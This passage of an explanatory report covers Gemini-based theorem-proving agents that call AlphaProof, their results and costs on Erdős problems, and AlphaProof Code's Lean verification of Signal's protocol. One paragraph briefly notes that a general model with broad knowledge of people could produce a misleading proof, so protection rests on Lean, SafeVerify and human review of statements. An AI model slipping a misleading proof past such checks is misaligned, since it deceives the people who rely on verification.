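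Researchers could test directly whether Gemini tracks AlphaProof's ability by having it estimate the chance of a proof before each call, then comparing the estimates with the results. They could also replace AlphaProof with a weaker prover without telling Gemini. Gemini should start writing smaller lemmas after a few unexpected failures if it is tracking the prover's actual ability, but the size of its lemmas should change much less if it is only following general advice about good sketches.

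AlphaProof still receives only Lean goals, whatever Gemini represents about it. Gemini can also be given encouragement. The basic agent's instructions, which are meant to influence Gemini's expectations, mention George Dantzig, who solved two famous open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework, and encourage Gemini to believe in its ability. There is no evidence on whether this helped. AlphaProof's network could not be given the same encouragement because its input has no place for it.

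### What the narrow prover added

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran agent D on all 353 Erdős problems that volunteers had translated into Lean by early February 2026, with up to 3,000 episodes per problem. It solved nine, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of the 492 conjectures about integer sequences, or 8.9%.

The nine Erdős results are Lean statements from seven numbered problems. Two are variants of the main problem, one of which Erdős did not pose. Two others are parts of problem 12, which dates from 1970, and an answer to the second part implies an answer to the first. After the proofs became public, people noticed that a small change to a construction in the original paper would have answered both parts. Mathematicians had written several papers on the problem without finding this change.

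Agent D also contributed to current research. In optimization, it proved a faster convergence rate for an algorithm that searches for a balance between two competing objectives. The researchers let it choose the algorithm's step sizes as well as write the proof, and it found a new step-size schedule that made the faster rate possible. In algebraic geometry, it solved a problem that had been open for about 15 years.

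All these results came from an agent that could call AlphaProof, so Tsoukalas and colleagues tested whether AlphaProof was necessary. They ran the other agents on the nine Erdős problems that agent D had solved. Agent A, which uses only Gemini and Lean, also solved all nine.

The agents differed more in cost. The paper compares them in detail on six of the problems:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
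| B against A | About equal on four problems, with B more efficient on 12(ii) and 125 |
| D against A and B | Two to five times cheaper on 125 and 138, but about half as cost-efficient on the other four |

Agent D was also much faster than A on problems 125 and 138. The costs of B and D exclude AlphaProof's computation, which was about 27.5 TPU-hours, or $60, per problem. Including it would change the comparison by no more than the margin of error.

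Comparing agents A and B is the best way to measure AlphaProof's contribution, because they differ only in whether they use AlphaProof. The comparison suggests a modest benefit on some problems. Agent D's larger savings on the two hardest problems cannot be credited to AlphaProof alone, because D also shares sketches among copies of Gemini.

The test favored D because it used only problems D had already solved, which makes A's perfect score more impressive. It could not show whether A can solve any of the other 344 problems. The costs are less certain because they varied widely from run to run.

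In these experiments, the strength of the general model, Gemini, determined whether the agent could solve a problem at all, while AlphaProof sometimes made the solution cheaper. Agent A solved none of the nine problems with either of two smaller models, Gemini 3.0 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Adding AlphaProof to the Gemini 3.0 Flash version did not help, even with 100 attempts per problem and a 24-hour limit. AlphaProof alone also solved none, although it had about 64 TPU-hours per problem, more than twice what it used as a tool.

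AlphaProof might have done better with test-time reinforcement learning, which these experiments did not include. But the smaller of the two training budgets in the *Nature* supplement, 50 TPU-days per problem, would cost about $2,600 at the hourly price Tsoukalas and colleagues paid. Running the basic agent usually cost a few hundred dollars.

There are still practical reasons to keep a narrow prover. Sixty dollars is a small part of the cost of a hard problem, and AlphaProof can quickly prove routine goals or show that a plan depends on a false one. But Tsoukalas and colleagues expect the full-featured agent's advantage to shrink as general models improve. They chose that agent because simpler ones had done poorly on contest problems when the work was being planned, and they were surprised by how well the basic agent did later.

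The argument that a prover is safer if it has little knowledge of people is also weaker here. AlphaProof's network may have very little, but Nexus needs Gemini to plan the proof, and Gemini has a great deal. Protection against a misleading proof then comes mainly from Lean, SafeVerify and the people who check that the statement is right.

### AlphaProof Code

In November 2026, Google DeepMind used the AlphaProof name again for a system that verifies software. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how the system proved security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the encryption protocol used by Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. One of these properties is that messages sent before an attacker breaks into a device remain secret.

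The proofs cover the compiled Arm machine code as well as the protocol's design. They total about 6.5 million lines of Lean. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, about 1.2 million lines concern the protocol's mathematics and 5.3 million connect that mathematics to the machine code.

Despite the name, the system probably does not use the prover that DeepMind trained by reinforcement learning. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced the work in a DeepMind post, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*. A passage quoted by Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, credits the proofs to "agents powered by Gemini Carbon" and does not mention the earlier prover. The Tom's Hardware account of the workflow identifies the model as Gemini 4 Carbon and does not mention the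 prover either. The agents could in principle have called AlphaProof as a tool, as in Nexus, but the published descriptions do not indicate that they did.

Chaudhuri and colleagues divide the work between an agent that writes specifications with human guidance and a team of agents that write proofs. A specification states what the program must do, so it has the same role as the Lean statement of a theorem. Human experts reviewed every specification, and the developers put more effort into specifications than into proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if it establishes the approved specification.

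The system can also prove that a program is insecure. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into an isolated copy of Signal's code. In both cases the agents produced a checked proof that the altered version was insecure, much as AlphaProof can disprove a faulty statement.

When general agents replace the specialized prover, the same model may both write proofs and track the prover's abilities. In Nexus, Gemini and AlphaProof are clearly different systems, so Gemini's description of AlphaProof's limits is about another system. AlphaProof Code gives separate instructions to the agents that organize the work and the agents that write proofs, but both apparently run on Gemini. When an organizing agent decides that a lemma is too large for a proof-writing agent, it may therefore be estimating the ability of another copy of the same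 model.
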